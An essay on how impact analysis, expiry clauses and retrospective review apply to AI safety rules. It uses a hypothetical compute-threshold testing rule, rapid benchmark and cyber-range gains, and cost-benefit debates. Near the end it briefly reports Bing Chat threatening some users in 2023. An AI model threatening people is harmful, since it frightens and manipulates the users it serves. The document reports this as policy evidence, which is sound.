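# Impact analysis, expiry dates and retrospective review for AI safety rules

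## The three tools, and how an AI rule becomes inaccurate

Governments adopt rules based on estimates of what the rules will do, and they have three main tools for finding and correcting bad estimates. Before adopting a rule, a government can use impact analysis to forecast the rule's costs and benefits and compare it with alternatives. Official documents often call this regulatory impact analysis or impact assessment. An expiry clause, or sunset clause, ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. Retrospective review examines what a rule has done since it took effect, to help officials decide whether to keep, change or repeal it.

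Governments developed these tools for subjects such as air pollution, road safety and banking, where the facts behind a rule usually change over years. AI safety rules are legal duties on AI developers to limit severe harm from their models, whose abilities can change within months. People who study regulation disagree about whether the tools can keep up.

### One rule from problem to repeal

A hypothetical rule would require any developer that trains an AI model with more than 10^25 computing operations to test, before releasing it, whether the model can break into a company's computer network, and to send the results to a regulator.

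Officials want the rule because they fear that criminals will use a new model to attack companies, and that developers racing to market have little reason to check for this. They then write an impact analysis, though in practice they have quite often already settled on the rule. The analysis estimates what developers will spend on testing, how much harm the tests will prevent, and whether some other measure would do better. It compares these effects with a baseline, which is what would have happened without the rule. If every developer the rule covers would have run the tests anyway, the rule adds almost no cost and prevents almost no harm. Some impact analyses are a few pages of prose, and others are hundreds of pages of economic modelling. In the United States, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) checks the analyses for major rules and can press an agency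 to change the rule itself.

Next the agency publishes its proposal and invites comments. Developers might say that the 10^25 threshold is too low, and security researchers might say that the test is too easy. The agency answers the comments, usually amends some details, and adopts the rule. In the US, opponents can then ask a court to strike it down. The process is looser when a legislature writes a duty directly into a statute. In the EU, for example, the European Commission analyses its own proposal, but the Parliament and the member states can then add provisions that the analysis never covered, as they did with the compute threshold in the AI Act.

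Once the rule is in force, evidence accumulates, including test results, compliance costs and whether break-ins happened. A retrospective review compares that evidence with the baseline. Such reviews can find mistakes that nobody is defending. According to Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI*, the US Department of Labor brought its chemical hazard labels into line with the international standard after one such review, which cut manufacturers' costs by about $2.5 billion over five years.

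A review clause orders a retrospective review by a set date and keeps the rule in force even if the regulator misses the date, whereas an expiry clause ends the rule unless the legislature acts in time. Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, describes several kinds of expiry clause. The simplest ends a law without any evaluation, which suits emergency powers. Others allow renewal after a trial period, and the drafter must then decide how long the trial lasts, which criteria evaluators will apply, how large a majority renewal needs, and whether a renewed law becomes permanent or starts another trial. Frazier recommends such clauses for AI laws but concedes that they have often disappointed. Legislators win over opponents by promising a careful review, the political mood changes, the evaluation leaves out something important, and the temporary law becomes permanent. A vague clause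 also leaves companies unsure whether compliance is worth the money.

### Company impact assessments

An impact analysis is sometimes called an "impact assessment", but a company impact assessment is a different document. In it, a firm assesses its own AI system and how the system may affect people, usually before putting it to use. A government produces an impact analysis to assess a rule. A law that requires firms to write company impact assessments may or may not have gone through an impact analysis itself.

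Colorado's SB 205, in the form the legislature first passed, is the usual American example. A business that used AI in decisions with a significant effect on a customer's access to an essential service, or on its price, had to record the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits, and consider whether it might disadvantage people of a particular race, sex, age or other protected group. *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* criticises the law but accepts that this makes sense for a bank that trains a model on its old loan records, because the bank has one system and one decision, and the records may well reflect past discrimination. The paper then imagines a dentist who tries a general-purpose model on paperwork and, within a minute, gets a plan to reorganise the practice and its prices. The law would require the dentist to describe the intended uses before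 using the model, when the dentist cannot yet know what they are.

A reader fairly replied that a dentist who cannot say what the model will do perhaps should not let it handle prices yet. Still, the critic is right that the form does not fit the technology, because lawmakers designed it for systems that do one thing and general models do many. Any AI rule can have the same problem, including one that has been through every step of the life cycle above.

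### Three ways for a rule to be wrong

An accurate rule covers the models that cause the problem, requires measures that reduce it, and has roughly the costs and benefits that officials forecast. The invented rule could be inaccurate in each of these ways.

A training-compute threshold is the number of computing operations used in training above which a rule applies to an AI model. Developers can calculate their count from their hardware and how long they use it. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), and keeps them busy 40% of the time. That comes to 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6, or just over 10^25 operations, so a rule with a threshold of 10^25 would apply to the model. Regulators like the measure because a developer knows the figure before training ends, and because calculating it doesn't require agreement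 on what "dangerous" means. Its weakness is that compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do.

The rule can therefore cover the wrong models, because developers can improve what a model can do after training without changing the count. In July 2026, OpenAI found that two settings tripled the score of its model GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of small games that come without instructions (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed long histories. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same model inside a harness, meaning software that organises a model's work. They had it write each game's rules as a program and check the program against the game. The harness raised the model's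 score on the public set of games from 13.33% to 95.35% without any change to the model itself.

GPT-5.6 Sol was among the strongest models of its day, so a compute threshold would very likely have covered it with or without the harness. The tests also used puzzle games, not burglary. The results show only that measured ability can differ sevenfold at a fixed amount of training compute. A model somewhat below the threshold could therefore have the abilities that officials had in mind when they set it.

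Evidence from hacking tests is closer to the invented rule. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the strongest models by six to ten months. The gap has since narrowed to about four months, according to The Decoder's report of AISI's later work, and the open-weight models run at a fraction of the cost. AISI cautioned that open-weight developers may not match the latest advances as quickly. Whether the threshold covers these models depends on how much compute they needed, and developers who follow others can often manage with less.

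A rule can also become too broad. As chips get faster and cheaper, a threshold that only a handful of developers could reach when the rule was adopted may, some years later, cover firms whose models are ordinary by then.

A rule that covers the right models can still require the wrong measures. Frazier gives an example from trucking. American rules require the driver of a stopped lorry to set out warning triangles, so a company running driverless lorries may have to pay someone to ride along and do it. Flashing lights on the lorry would work, but regulators have not approved the change. An AI rule could become outdated in the same way if it named a particular test. Suppose the invented rule required developers to report whether their model could take over the best simulated network available in early 2026. Within months all the strongest models would succeed, and the regulator would receive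 identical reports about models of very different strength. AISI predicted in April 2026 that test networks without defences would soon fail to separate the most capable models from one another.

The remaining kind of error is in the estimates of costs and benefits. Suppose the impact analysis forecast that 12 developers would cross the rule's threshold and spend $3 million a year each, for a total of $36 million. If cheaper chips bring 50 developers over the threshold, the total is $150 million, even though the rule hasn't changed. (The estimate per developer could also be too high, since AI agents may make testing cheaper.) Benefits can fall short even if the tests are good. Suppose covered developers respond to bad results by watching for misuse and blocking suspicious users. According to The Decoder, such safeguards depend on controlling access to a model, which nobody can do once people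 have downloaded it. If criminals can get similar abilities from an open-weight model four months later, the rule gives companies four months to repair their defences. That time is valuable, but an analysis that assumed the rule would prevent the attacks entirely would have overstated the benefit.

### Eight months, and review periods of three to ten years

Two cases from 2026 give a sense of how quickly these errors could build up.

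In ARC-AGI-3 a player sees a grid of coloured cells and a set of legal moves, and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares how many moves a model makes with how many people need on their first attempt. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) introduced the test in *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every game and the leading AI systems scored below 1%. In July the best verified score on the standard setup was 7.78%, according to Zeng and colleagues. In early September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had scored 70.3% on the standard setup, a result that ARC Prize announced and Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

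Most of that rise came in about two months of the summer. An official who looked at the scores in early July, with more than three months of data, would have seen a slow climb through single figures and might reasonably have forecast that it would continue at the same pace.

The other case is AISI's own. One of its simulated company networks, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all of them, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The network was small and weakly defended, so AISI began building harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December AISI announced, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*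 (2026), that both models had broken into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI's Zero Energy cyber test took five months to design, build and secure, and that two models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake had given them extra access at the start, so the result overstates what a member of the public could do with either model. The result is more useful as evidence about forecasting, because few organisations know more about AI hacking ability than AISI, and it badly misjudged how long its own test would hold.

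Both intervals are roughly eight months. Review periods in law are much longer. The European Commission must evaluate the EU's Digital Markets Act every three years. The US Clean Air Act requires a review of national air-quality standards every five years, and the Regulatory Flexibility Act allows ten years for reviewing rules that heavily affect small firms. If a government had adopted the invented rule in March 2026 with a three-year review, the review would be due in March 2029, after more than four eight-month intervals. A ten-year review would come after about fifteen.

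The comparison probably makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. People who design tests pick tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero and have a lot of room to rise. Some parts of a rule, such as a duty to report serious accidents, may also go out of date slowly because they don't depend on the best model's latest scores. Thresholds and named tests go out of date faster, and those are the parts an engineer can act on.

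### Four views

Supporters of impact analysis say a government should forecast a rule's effects before adopting it, because mistakes are easiest to fix while the rule is still a draft. Opponents reply that required analysis delays both new rules and corrections to old ones, and that the delay does more harm than the analysis does good. Advocates of provisional rules would act early on thin evidence and write into the rule a date for revising, renewing or dropping it. Others would have the law impose a general duty, such as reasonable care, and leave the numbers and named tests to regulators, standards bodies or developers, who would update them.

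These camps disagree about how accurately governments have forecast the effects of rules, whether required analysis improves rules or mainly slows them, whether officials carry out the reviews they schedule and then change anything, and whether an expiry date leads a legislature to update a rule or just extend it. Past regulation can help answer these questions. The camps also disagree about whether a faulty rule does more harm than a year or two with no rule, which is a matter of judgement.

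## The case for analysing before regulating

Supporters of impact analysis worry that even well-meaning officials can regulate badly. An agency exists to reduce one kind of harm, its staff care about that harm, and other people pay for what it requires. Stephen Breyer, shortly before he joined the US Supreme Court, used the term "tunnel vision" for what happens when each employee pursues the agency's one goal so conscientiously that the agency does more harm than good. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, John Graham and Paul Noe (2026) quote Breyer and argue that OIRA can correct for this because its staff see rules from many agencies and consider all the effects together. Graham ran OIRA under President George W. Bush and Noe advised him there, and they warn readers that they may be biased.

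The view is less partisan than it sounds. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Obama, coined the phrase "cost-benefit state" for a government that judges rules by whether their benefits justify their costs. Richard Revesz, who ran it under President Biden, has urged progressives to support the method. Graham and Noe disagree with Revesz about much of the history, but they do not dispute his claim that the method has no inherent bias towards more or less regulation.

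*Improving Regulation*, Hahn and Litan's (2000) testimony to a House subcommittee, used the government's own figures to review 168 final rules that US agencies issued between 1981 and mid-1996. Together the rules had net benefits of close to $2 trillion, but fewer than half had benefits larger than their costs. Dropping the rest would have added about $300 billion to the net benefits, and nobody could have identified those rules without analysing each one. Hahn and Litan concede that officials may have weighed the numbers and set them aside because the numbers left out something important, a possibility that matters a good deal for AI.

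Supporters also expect analysis to restrain lobbying. James Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, fears that a few large AI companies will shape the rules to burden their rivals, for instance by supporting licences that small firms cannot afford. If officials must publish the costs to small firms and the alternatives they rejected, outsiders can at least see when a rule favours large companies. Hahn and Litan wanted every analysis published online before White House review began. But lobbyists can also dispute the numbers, and AI developers hold most of the data on testing costs.

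A published forecast is useful later as well. Broughel advises regulators to name in advance the data they will track and the interim results they expect. If officials write down that a rule will cover 12 developers at $3 million each, a reviewer can count the developers and add up the bills. (How close such forecasts have come is a question for the record of older rules.)

In the US, analysis also helps a rule survive in court. The Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that the Environmental Protection Agency had to consider cost before finding regulation "appropriate and necessary". In 2026 a federal court in Texas threw out a Federal Trade Commission rule on merger notifications, partly because the commission had not shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs. Judges could well treat an AI rule the same way. Analysis gives less protection against Congress,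 which can cancel a recent rule by resolution, whatever its net benefits. President Trump had signed 22 such resolutions in his second term by early February 2026.

Graham and Noe consider analysis and review cheap. OIRA costs less than $10 million a year, so if it improves one $1 billion rule by 10%, the $100 million gain is more than ten times its annual budget. Their calculation leaves out what agencies spend on writing the analyses and what the public loses while a good rule is delayed.

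### The steps of an impact analysis

American agencies follow Circular A-4, guidance from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that contains OIRA. A White House primer, *Circular A-4, Regulatory Impact Analysis*, lists the steps of an impact analysis in order. The steps are easiest to follow when applied to the hypothetical rule requiring developers to test large models for hacking ability.

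Officials first explain why the rule is needed. When a criminal uses a model to attack a company, the developer usually doesn't pay for the damage, so it has too little reason to check the model for such misuse beforehand. Economists call this a market failure.

The analyst then chooses a baseline and the number of years to cover. The number of years can change the result considerably. Because chips get cheaper, a three-year analysis of a compute threshold might count 12 developers, while a ten-year analysis might count 50.

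Officials then choose alternatives, and under the circular they should generally compare at least three: the option they prefer, a stricter one and a milder one. For the invented rule, they might compare thresholds of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Broughel would find that too narrow. He lists nine options for the safety of driverless cars, including no action, liability law, voluntary guidelines and a federal accident database. He objects that a regulator who compares only versions of mandatory testing has skipped most of them.

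For each alternative, officials list the consequences and express as many as they can in money. Engineers' time and computing have market prices, but for deaths agencies use the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to lower their chance of dying by one in 100,000, the group would pay $13 million for one fewer expected death. US transport officials have valued a statistical life at about that amount in recent years.

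Money in the future counts for less than money now, so officials apply a discount rate, a yearly percentage by which they reduce later costs and benefits. Avoiding $100 million of harm in ten years is worth about $51 million today at a 7% rate and $82 million at 2%. Finally, officials describe the effects they could not price and show how the result changes when their assumptions change. For rules with effects above $1 billion a year, they are supposed to attach probabilities to the main uncertainties.

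### The guidance in force in 2026, and the EU's procedure

In 2026, agencies use the 2003 version of Circular A-4. OMB issued a replacement in November 2023 that had a default discount rate of 2%, gave more attention to who gains and loses, and allowed more room to count effects outside the United States. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB rescinded that version in February 2025 and reinstated the old one, which uses rates of 3% and 7%. President Trump had ordered the change in an executive order on deregulation. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that a higher rate makes it more likely that present costs outweigh future benefits.

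The discount rate probably matters less for AI than for climate, because much of the harm that officials fear would come within a few years. Whether the analysis counts effects abroad may matter more. Under the 2003 text, officials concentrate on effects on people in the United States and report effects abroad separately. A rule to prevent hacking that mostly protected hospitals in Japan and Brazil would therefore look weak, even if the models were built in California.

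The full analysis applies to rules with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or with serious adverse effects on areas such as jobs, competition or public safety, according to OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026). The invented rule would cost 12 developers $36 million a year, well below the threshold. But benefits count too, so it would qualify if officials expected it to prevent $100 million of damage a year. Whether the rule gets a full analysis could therefore depend on the estimate that is hardest to make. Since 2025, independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission have also had to submit rules to OIRA, under the White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025).

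The European Commission follows a similar sequence before it proposes a law. It consults the public, then drafts an impact assessment that covers the problem, the reasons for acting at EU level, the options and a plan for later evaluation. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, a panel of Commission officials and outside experts, reviews the draft, and a negative opinion normally means the staff must rework it. Commission staff can compare options on several criteria without converting everything to euros, which suits effects on fundamental rights. In 2016, the Parliament and the member states agreed to assess the impact of their own substantial amendments when they consider it appropriate, but they have rarely done so.

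### Where an AI rule strains the method

These steps require officials to predict what would happen without the rule, and there is little agreement about that for AI. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, in *Artificial intelligence* (2026), found that most studies expect AI to raise productivity but disagree about how much, when and for whom. Officials therefore have a wide range of estimates to choose from when working out what a delay to new models would cost. Developers' behaviour is also uncertain. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test systems before release. A testing rule adds little if they keep that promise, but a lot if competition weakens it.

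The other difficulty is that few of the worst harms have happened. An agency considering a seat-belt rule can count crashes, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes. In *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance*, a study for the UK government, Frontier Economics modelled compliance costs but could not quantify the harm that rules would prevent. An analysis that quantifies only costs will make almost any safety rule look bad.

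Delaying AI to wait for better data on its harms may not help. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) finds that whether a society should delay AI until it understands the harms depends on how regulators learn about them. If they learn from real-world use, slower adoption means slower learning, which generally favours adopting AI faster. This is a good argument for harms that people can notice and correct, such as bad medical advice, but a poor one for an accident that nobody can undo.

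In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Gibson and Tang (2025) accept that standard benefit-cost analysis doesn't suit AI rules when costs and benefits are highly uncertain and the harm could be "near-existential", but they still favour analysis. They consider substitutes including break-even analysis, the precautionary principle and real options, and they want regulators to reason more rigorously in words where numbers are missing. They also suggest a standard measure of regulatory risk, modelled on environmental regulation. AI has no equivalent of the single price per tonne of carbon dioxide that environmental officials can apply to many different rules.

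Gibson and Tang think policymakers should err on the side of caution, given what could go wrong. Sunstein is a well-known critic of the precautionary principle, and Broughel agrees with him, pointing out that caution can also harm people. By some estimates, European regulation delayed golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by as much as ten years. But Broughel accepts that strict controls can make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible. His example is software that would probably give people easy methods for making dangerous pathogens. His disagreement with Gibson and Tang is smaller than their language suggests, and is mostly about how likely the harm must be.

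In finance, a real option is a company's ability to postpone, expand or abandon an investment, which is valuable because the company can wait for information before committing itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule would make developers spend $600 million on testing facilities they could never resell, and that officials think there is an even chance the danger is real. If it is real, the rule prevents $100 million of harm this year and $1 billion later. Adopting the rule now has an expected benefit of $550 million, which is $50 million less than the cost. If officials instead wait a year and learn the truth, developers spend the money only if the danger is real, and the even chance of a $400 million gain is worth $200 million. So officials should wait. But if the harm this year would be $800 million, they should adopt the rule now, because that is worth $300 million and waiting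 is still worth $200 million.

People draw opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Value of Waiting* uses it to argue for holding back AI bills. *Radical Optionality* accepts that governments should avoid overregulating early, but only if they use the time to build the expertise and legal authority to act competently later. Gibson and Tang treat the rule itself as the investment, and want regulators to monitor it and be willing to reopen it. Waiting makes sense only if officials learn something in the meantime and the harm during the wait is small, and neither is obviously true of hacking or biological weapons. There is also less reason to wait when compliance costs are recoverable, as with a rule requiring test software that is easy to switch off.

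### A break-even calculation

Break-even analysis is the most practical of these substitutes. Officials who cannot estimate a benefit work out how large it would have to be to justify the rule's cost, then judge whether a benefit that size is plausible. The 2003 circular already recommends this when important benefits have no price.

As an invented example, suppose a rule costs $500 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion AI accident by a tenth. If the chance without the rule is *p*, the rule prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × *p* × $100 billion, or $10 billion × *p*, each year. That equals the rule's cost when *p* is 5%, so the rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost if such an accident would otherwise happen more often than about once in 20 years. For a $1 trillion accident, the break-even chance is 0.5%, or once in 200 years. In general, the break-even chance is the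 rule's yearly cost divided by the product of the loss and the share of the risk that the rule removes.

| Cut in the chance of an accident | Break-even yearly chance, $100 billion accident | Break-even yearly chance, $1 trillion accident |
|---|---|---|
| By half | 1% | 0.1% |
| By a tenth | 5% | 0.5% |
| By a hundredth | 50% | 5% |

The calculation can make some arguments about probability unnecessary. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of an accident at 1% a year and another puts it at 3%. The rule fails on both estimates if the accident would cost $100 billion, and passes on both if it would cost $1 trillion. Officials need a precise probability only when the rule passes on some plausible estimates and fails on others.

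Regulators still have to estimate the probability of an accident, the size of the loss and the effect of the rule, and their estimate of the rule's effect is probably the least reliable. A testing rule might cut the risk by a tenth if every dangerous model came from a developer it covered. If criminals can download a similar model a few months later, the reduction may be closer to a hundredth, and the rule would then justify its cost only if there were a 50% chance of a $100 billion accident every year. This calculation also ignores people's willingness to pay extra to avoid ruin, as they do when they buy fire insurance, so a government might reasonably adopt a rule whose expected benefits fall a little short of its cost.

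Break-even analysis can also mislead officials who don't compare alternatives. A cheaper rule that costs $100 million and cuts the chance of the same $100 billion accident by a twentieth would break even at a yearly chance of 2%. At 6%, the $500 million rule has an expected net benefit of $100 million, so an official who checked only that it breaks even at 5% would approve it. But the cheaper rule has an expected net benefit of $200 million, and the expensive rule is the better choice only above 8%.

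### Pascal's mugging

Cost-benefit analysis becomes unreliable when the possible loss is enormous. At $13 million a life, a $100 billion accident is equivalent to about 7,700 deaths. The same price applied to all eight billion people alive puts the loss from human extinction at roughly $100 quadrillion, around a thousand times the world's yearly output. Economists derived the price from what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, and it has no clear meaning at that scale. If officials used it anyway, the $500 million rule would be worth its cost as long as it removed a tenth of a one-in-20-million yearly risk of extinction, and nobody can show that the risk is lower than that.

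Broughel calls this kind of reasoning "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises an immense reward in return. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can promise a reward large enough that the expected value favours handing over the wallet. Broughel thinks advocates of AI regulation can win any argument the same way, by claiming that some measure slightly reduces the chance of extinction. In such cases, he would set aside the benefit-cost calculation and ask for empirical evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed remedy works. He accepts that a proposal with both may deserve significant resources.

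He is right about the one-in-20-million case, but the objection applies only when the probability is tiny and no evidence supports it. The break-even chance for the $100 billion accident was 5%, so a rule that has to meet that threshold does not depend on a remote possibility. Officials can also have evidence about a danger before a disaster happens. In AISI's tests, models broke into simulated company networks that had no active defenders, which shows that they have one of the abilities a serious attack would require, though not that a catastrophe is coming. Demanding proof that a remedy works is harder to defend for an accident that can happen only once, since the proof would come too late. Trials on smaller incidents are probably the best evidence available.

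Climate economists had a similar debate. Martin Weitzman showed that under some assumptions a small chance of extreme warming can make the expected loss unlimited, so it outweighs everything else in the analysis. William Nordhaus replied that the result depends on special assumptions, such as people being willing to give up unlimited amounts to avoid catastrophe. One compromise is to cap the loss and publish the cap, so readers can see how much the result depends on it.

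Broughel goes further and argues that governments should favour resilience, meaning markets and wealth that help society adapt, over preventive rules. He considers eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks) and finds resilience the better choice in four and prevention clearly better in none. But in those four scenarios, such AI is impossible or harmless, or no policy would work. In the other four, where a policy could help, he concludes "prevention or resilience", so the count gives little reason to prefer either.

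His better point is that a rule can increase extreme risks as well as reduce them. A ban that stopped careful developers while rogue states or criminal groups carried on might raise the chance of catastrophe. Officials who assume in a break-even calculation that a rule cuts the risk by, say, a tenth therefore need a reason to think it cuts the risk at all.

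## The case that analysis costs more in delay than it gains

According to McGarity (2013), *Justice Denied*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, a US agency preparing an important rule usually hires consultants and spends one or more person-years of its own staff's time on the impact analysis. The total can exceed $1 million. Thomas McGarity is a law professor at the University of Texas and a past president of the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation. He accepts that officials often learn something useful from the analysis, but his main worry is that people go unprotected while officials do it.

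Critics like McGarity make three complaints that are easy to confuse. They say that analysis takes time, that it tends to produce weak rules because officials can count costs more easily than benefits, and that some agencies never propose a rule because they expect to lose an argument over numbers. Fixing one of these problems would not fix the others. A quick analysis, for example, can still leave out most of the benefits.

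### Time spent on analysis

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency adopting a rule only to publish the proposal, take comments and explain the final rule in a "concise general statement". Over the following decades, presidents added impact analysis and White House review, Congress required further analyses (including one of the effects on small businesses), and judges began striking down rules when an agency had overlooked an important aspect of the problem. Agencies now defend big rules with explanations hundreds of pages long. E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), called this ossification, and McGarity's *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process* (1992) gave the argument its classic form. When rulemaking becomes burdensome enough, agencies look for alternatives that give the public less say.

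The delay can lead to deaths. In 2013 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets American workplace standards, proposed limits on silica dust that it expected to save nearly 700 lives a year. If that estimate was right, each month of delay led to nearly 60 deaths that the limits would have prevented. *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis Neutral?* (Driesen, 2006) cites a study which estimated that the delay to an earlier OSHA standard, on benzene, caused between 30 and 490 extra leukaemia deaths.

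McGarity thinks rulemaking works reasonably well for routine matters such as pesticide limits, and he confines his claim to "high stakes" rules, which start a new programme, set an expensive precedent or cost companies a great deal. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012), a reply to the sceptics Yackee and Yackee (2012), puts the number of such rules at about 100 a year. An AI safety rule would almost certainly be high stakes, because it would start a new programme and bind some of the richest companies in the world.

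Ossification also makes rules harder to correct. After one long fight over a rule, an agency has a strong incentive to leave it alone, because any significant change means going through the procedure again. According to McGarity, EPA has rarely finished its five-yearly reviews of air-quality standards unless someone sued, and when it does finish a revision, the next review is already well under way. He adds that agencies become reluctant to try temporary rules, since they can't easily undo one that fails. For AI, this is probably the most serious part of the argument, because thresholds and named tests go out of date quickly.

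Impact analysis causes only some of the delay. Pierce mainly blames the courts and, to a lesser extent, Congress and the White House. Judges cannot strike down a rule just because the agency skipped the impact analysis that the president's order requires, though they can use a bad analysis as evidence that the rule is arbitrary. If a president abolished the requirement, agencies would still write hundreds of pages to satisfy judges.

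### Costs are easier to count than benefits

Frontier Economics could not quantify the harm that AI rules would prevent, and environmental regulators have had the same problem for decades. When EPA drafted a rule on polluted runoff from building sites, it estimated the cost of its preferred option at $2.46 billion. It could put a price on the benefits of less dredging and cheaper water storage and treatment, but not on fewer infections, open beaches or surviving wildlife. Estimates of the benefits it could price ranged from $610 million to $30.6 billion. The White House budget office, OMB, argued for a low figure and also objected that runoff was a local matter, and EPA dropped the rule.

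David Driesen, a law professor at Syracuse University, tested the claim that cost-benefit analysis favours neither side. He examined all 25 health, safety and environmental rules that OMB had significantly changed in reviews completed between June 2001 and July 2002, early in John Graham's time at OIRA. OMB sought weaker protection in 24 of them and stricter protection in none, and the remaining dispute had no discernible effect on safety. For 19 of the 25 rules, agencies had been unable to put a dollar value on any of the benefits. For the other six, they had found that benefits exceeded costs, but OMB still sought weaker protection.

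Driesen calls this a "one-way ratchet", and thinks the usual test would produce it even if OMB were impartial. In his invented example, cutting a pollutant by 50% costs $1 million and brings $700,000 in benefits. A 40% cut costs $500,000 and brings $600,000, and a 5% cut costs $10,000 and brings $100,000. A test that only forbids costs above benefits rules out the 50% cut and accepts the other two. It gives an agency that proposed 5% no reason to move to 40%, although the net benefit would rise from $90,000 to $100,000. Choosing the option with the largest net benefit would avoid the problem. The president's order on regulatory review encourages agencies to do that, but Driesen found that this approach had played a minor role in practice.

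Driesen's figures cover about a year under one administration, and they don't show that the weaker rules were worse. If agencies have tunnel vision, as Breyer argued, an impartial reviewer would mostly ask them for weaker rules. Driesen concedes that some readers will see the lack of neutrality as a virtue. But it is hard to describe a reviewer as maximising net benefits if it never asks for a stronger rule, even when the benefits are several times the costs.

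In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling object that cost-benefit analysis requires officials to put a dollar value on lives, illness and damage to nature. With Rachel Massey, they also asked whether past successes would have passed such an analysis, and their best example is lead in petrol. In the 1970s EPA ordered an 80% cut although it could neither prove that lead from exhaust was harming people nor estimate by how much. A three-judge appeal panel rejected the order as speculative, but the full court restored it in 1976 by five votes to four. Lead levels in Americans' blood then fell, which gave researchers the data to estimate what a further cut would achieve. EPA used a cost-benefit analysis to tighten the limits again in 1985. Ackerman and Heinzerling conclude, and Driesen agrees, that if EPA had waited for the numbers in the 1970s,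 it might still not have them.

### Rules that agencies never propose

The US Department of Transportation told congressional investigators in the 1990s that it did not propose certain provisions because it knew OIRA would not accept them. The effect on chemical regulation was greater. EPA studied asbestos for more than ten years before banning it, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out the ban, partly because EPA had relied on benefits it could not quantify. When Driesen wrote in 2006, EPA had not banned any chemical under the same law since. Asbestos was an unusually easy case because it causes a disease that nothing else causes.

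The US road-safety agency had largely given up writing rules by the mid-1980s and recalled defective cars instead. Mashaw and Harfst attribute this mainly to defeats in court and also to the Reagan administration's regulatory reforms. An AI regulator could also turn from writing rules to pursuing developers after something goes wrong, but that is a poor substitute if what matters most is preventing the first serious accident.

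Rules that were never proposed are hard to study, because researchers who time rulemakings start from proposed rules. Companies can also help keep rules from being proposed. Under American pesticide law, according to Driesen, manufacturers held off regulation partly by not producing the data that EPA needed to assess the risk. An AI regulator that had to put a monetary value on the danger before acting would likewise depend on data from the firms it wanted to regulate.

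### The demand for evidence before AI rules

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, saying regulation must rest on empirical evidence. That year Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that require a heavy commitment. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that such a standard makes the evidence harder to get.

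Casper and colleagues base their case on how people produce evidence about AI. Researchers study what they can measure, and laboratory tests are a poor guide to how a model will affect a society. A run of successes can mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before exploding on its tenth launch. Companies also choose what to disclose. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat after it threatened some users in 2023, but never published a report on the causes. Casper and colleagues also compare the demand for more proof with the tactics of the tobacco industry, quoting S. J. Green, a former research head of British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". They point out that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to AI companies that the article did not disclose.

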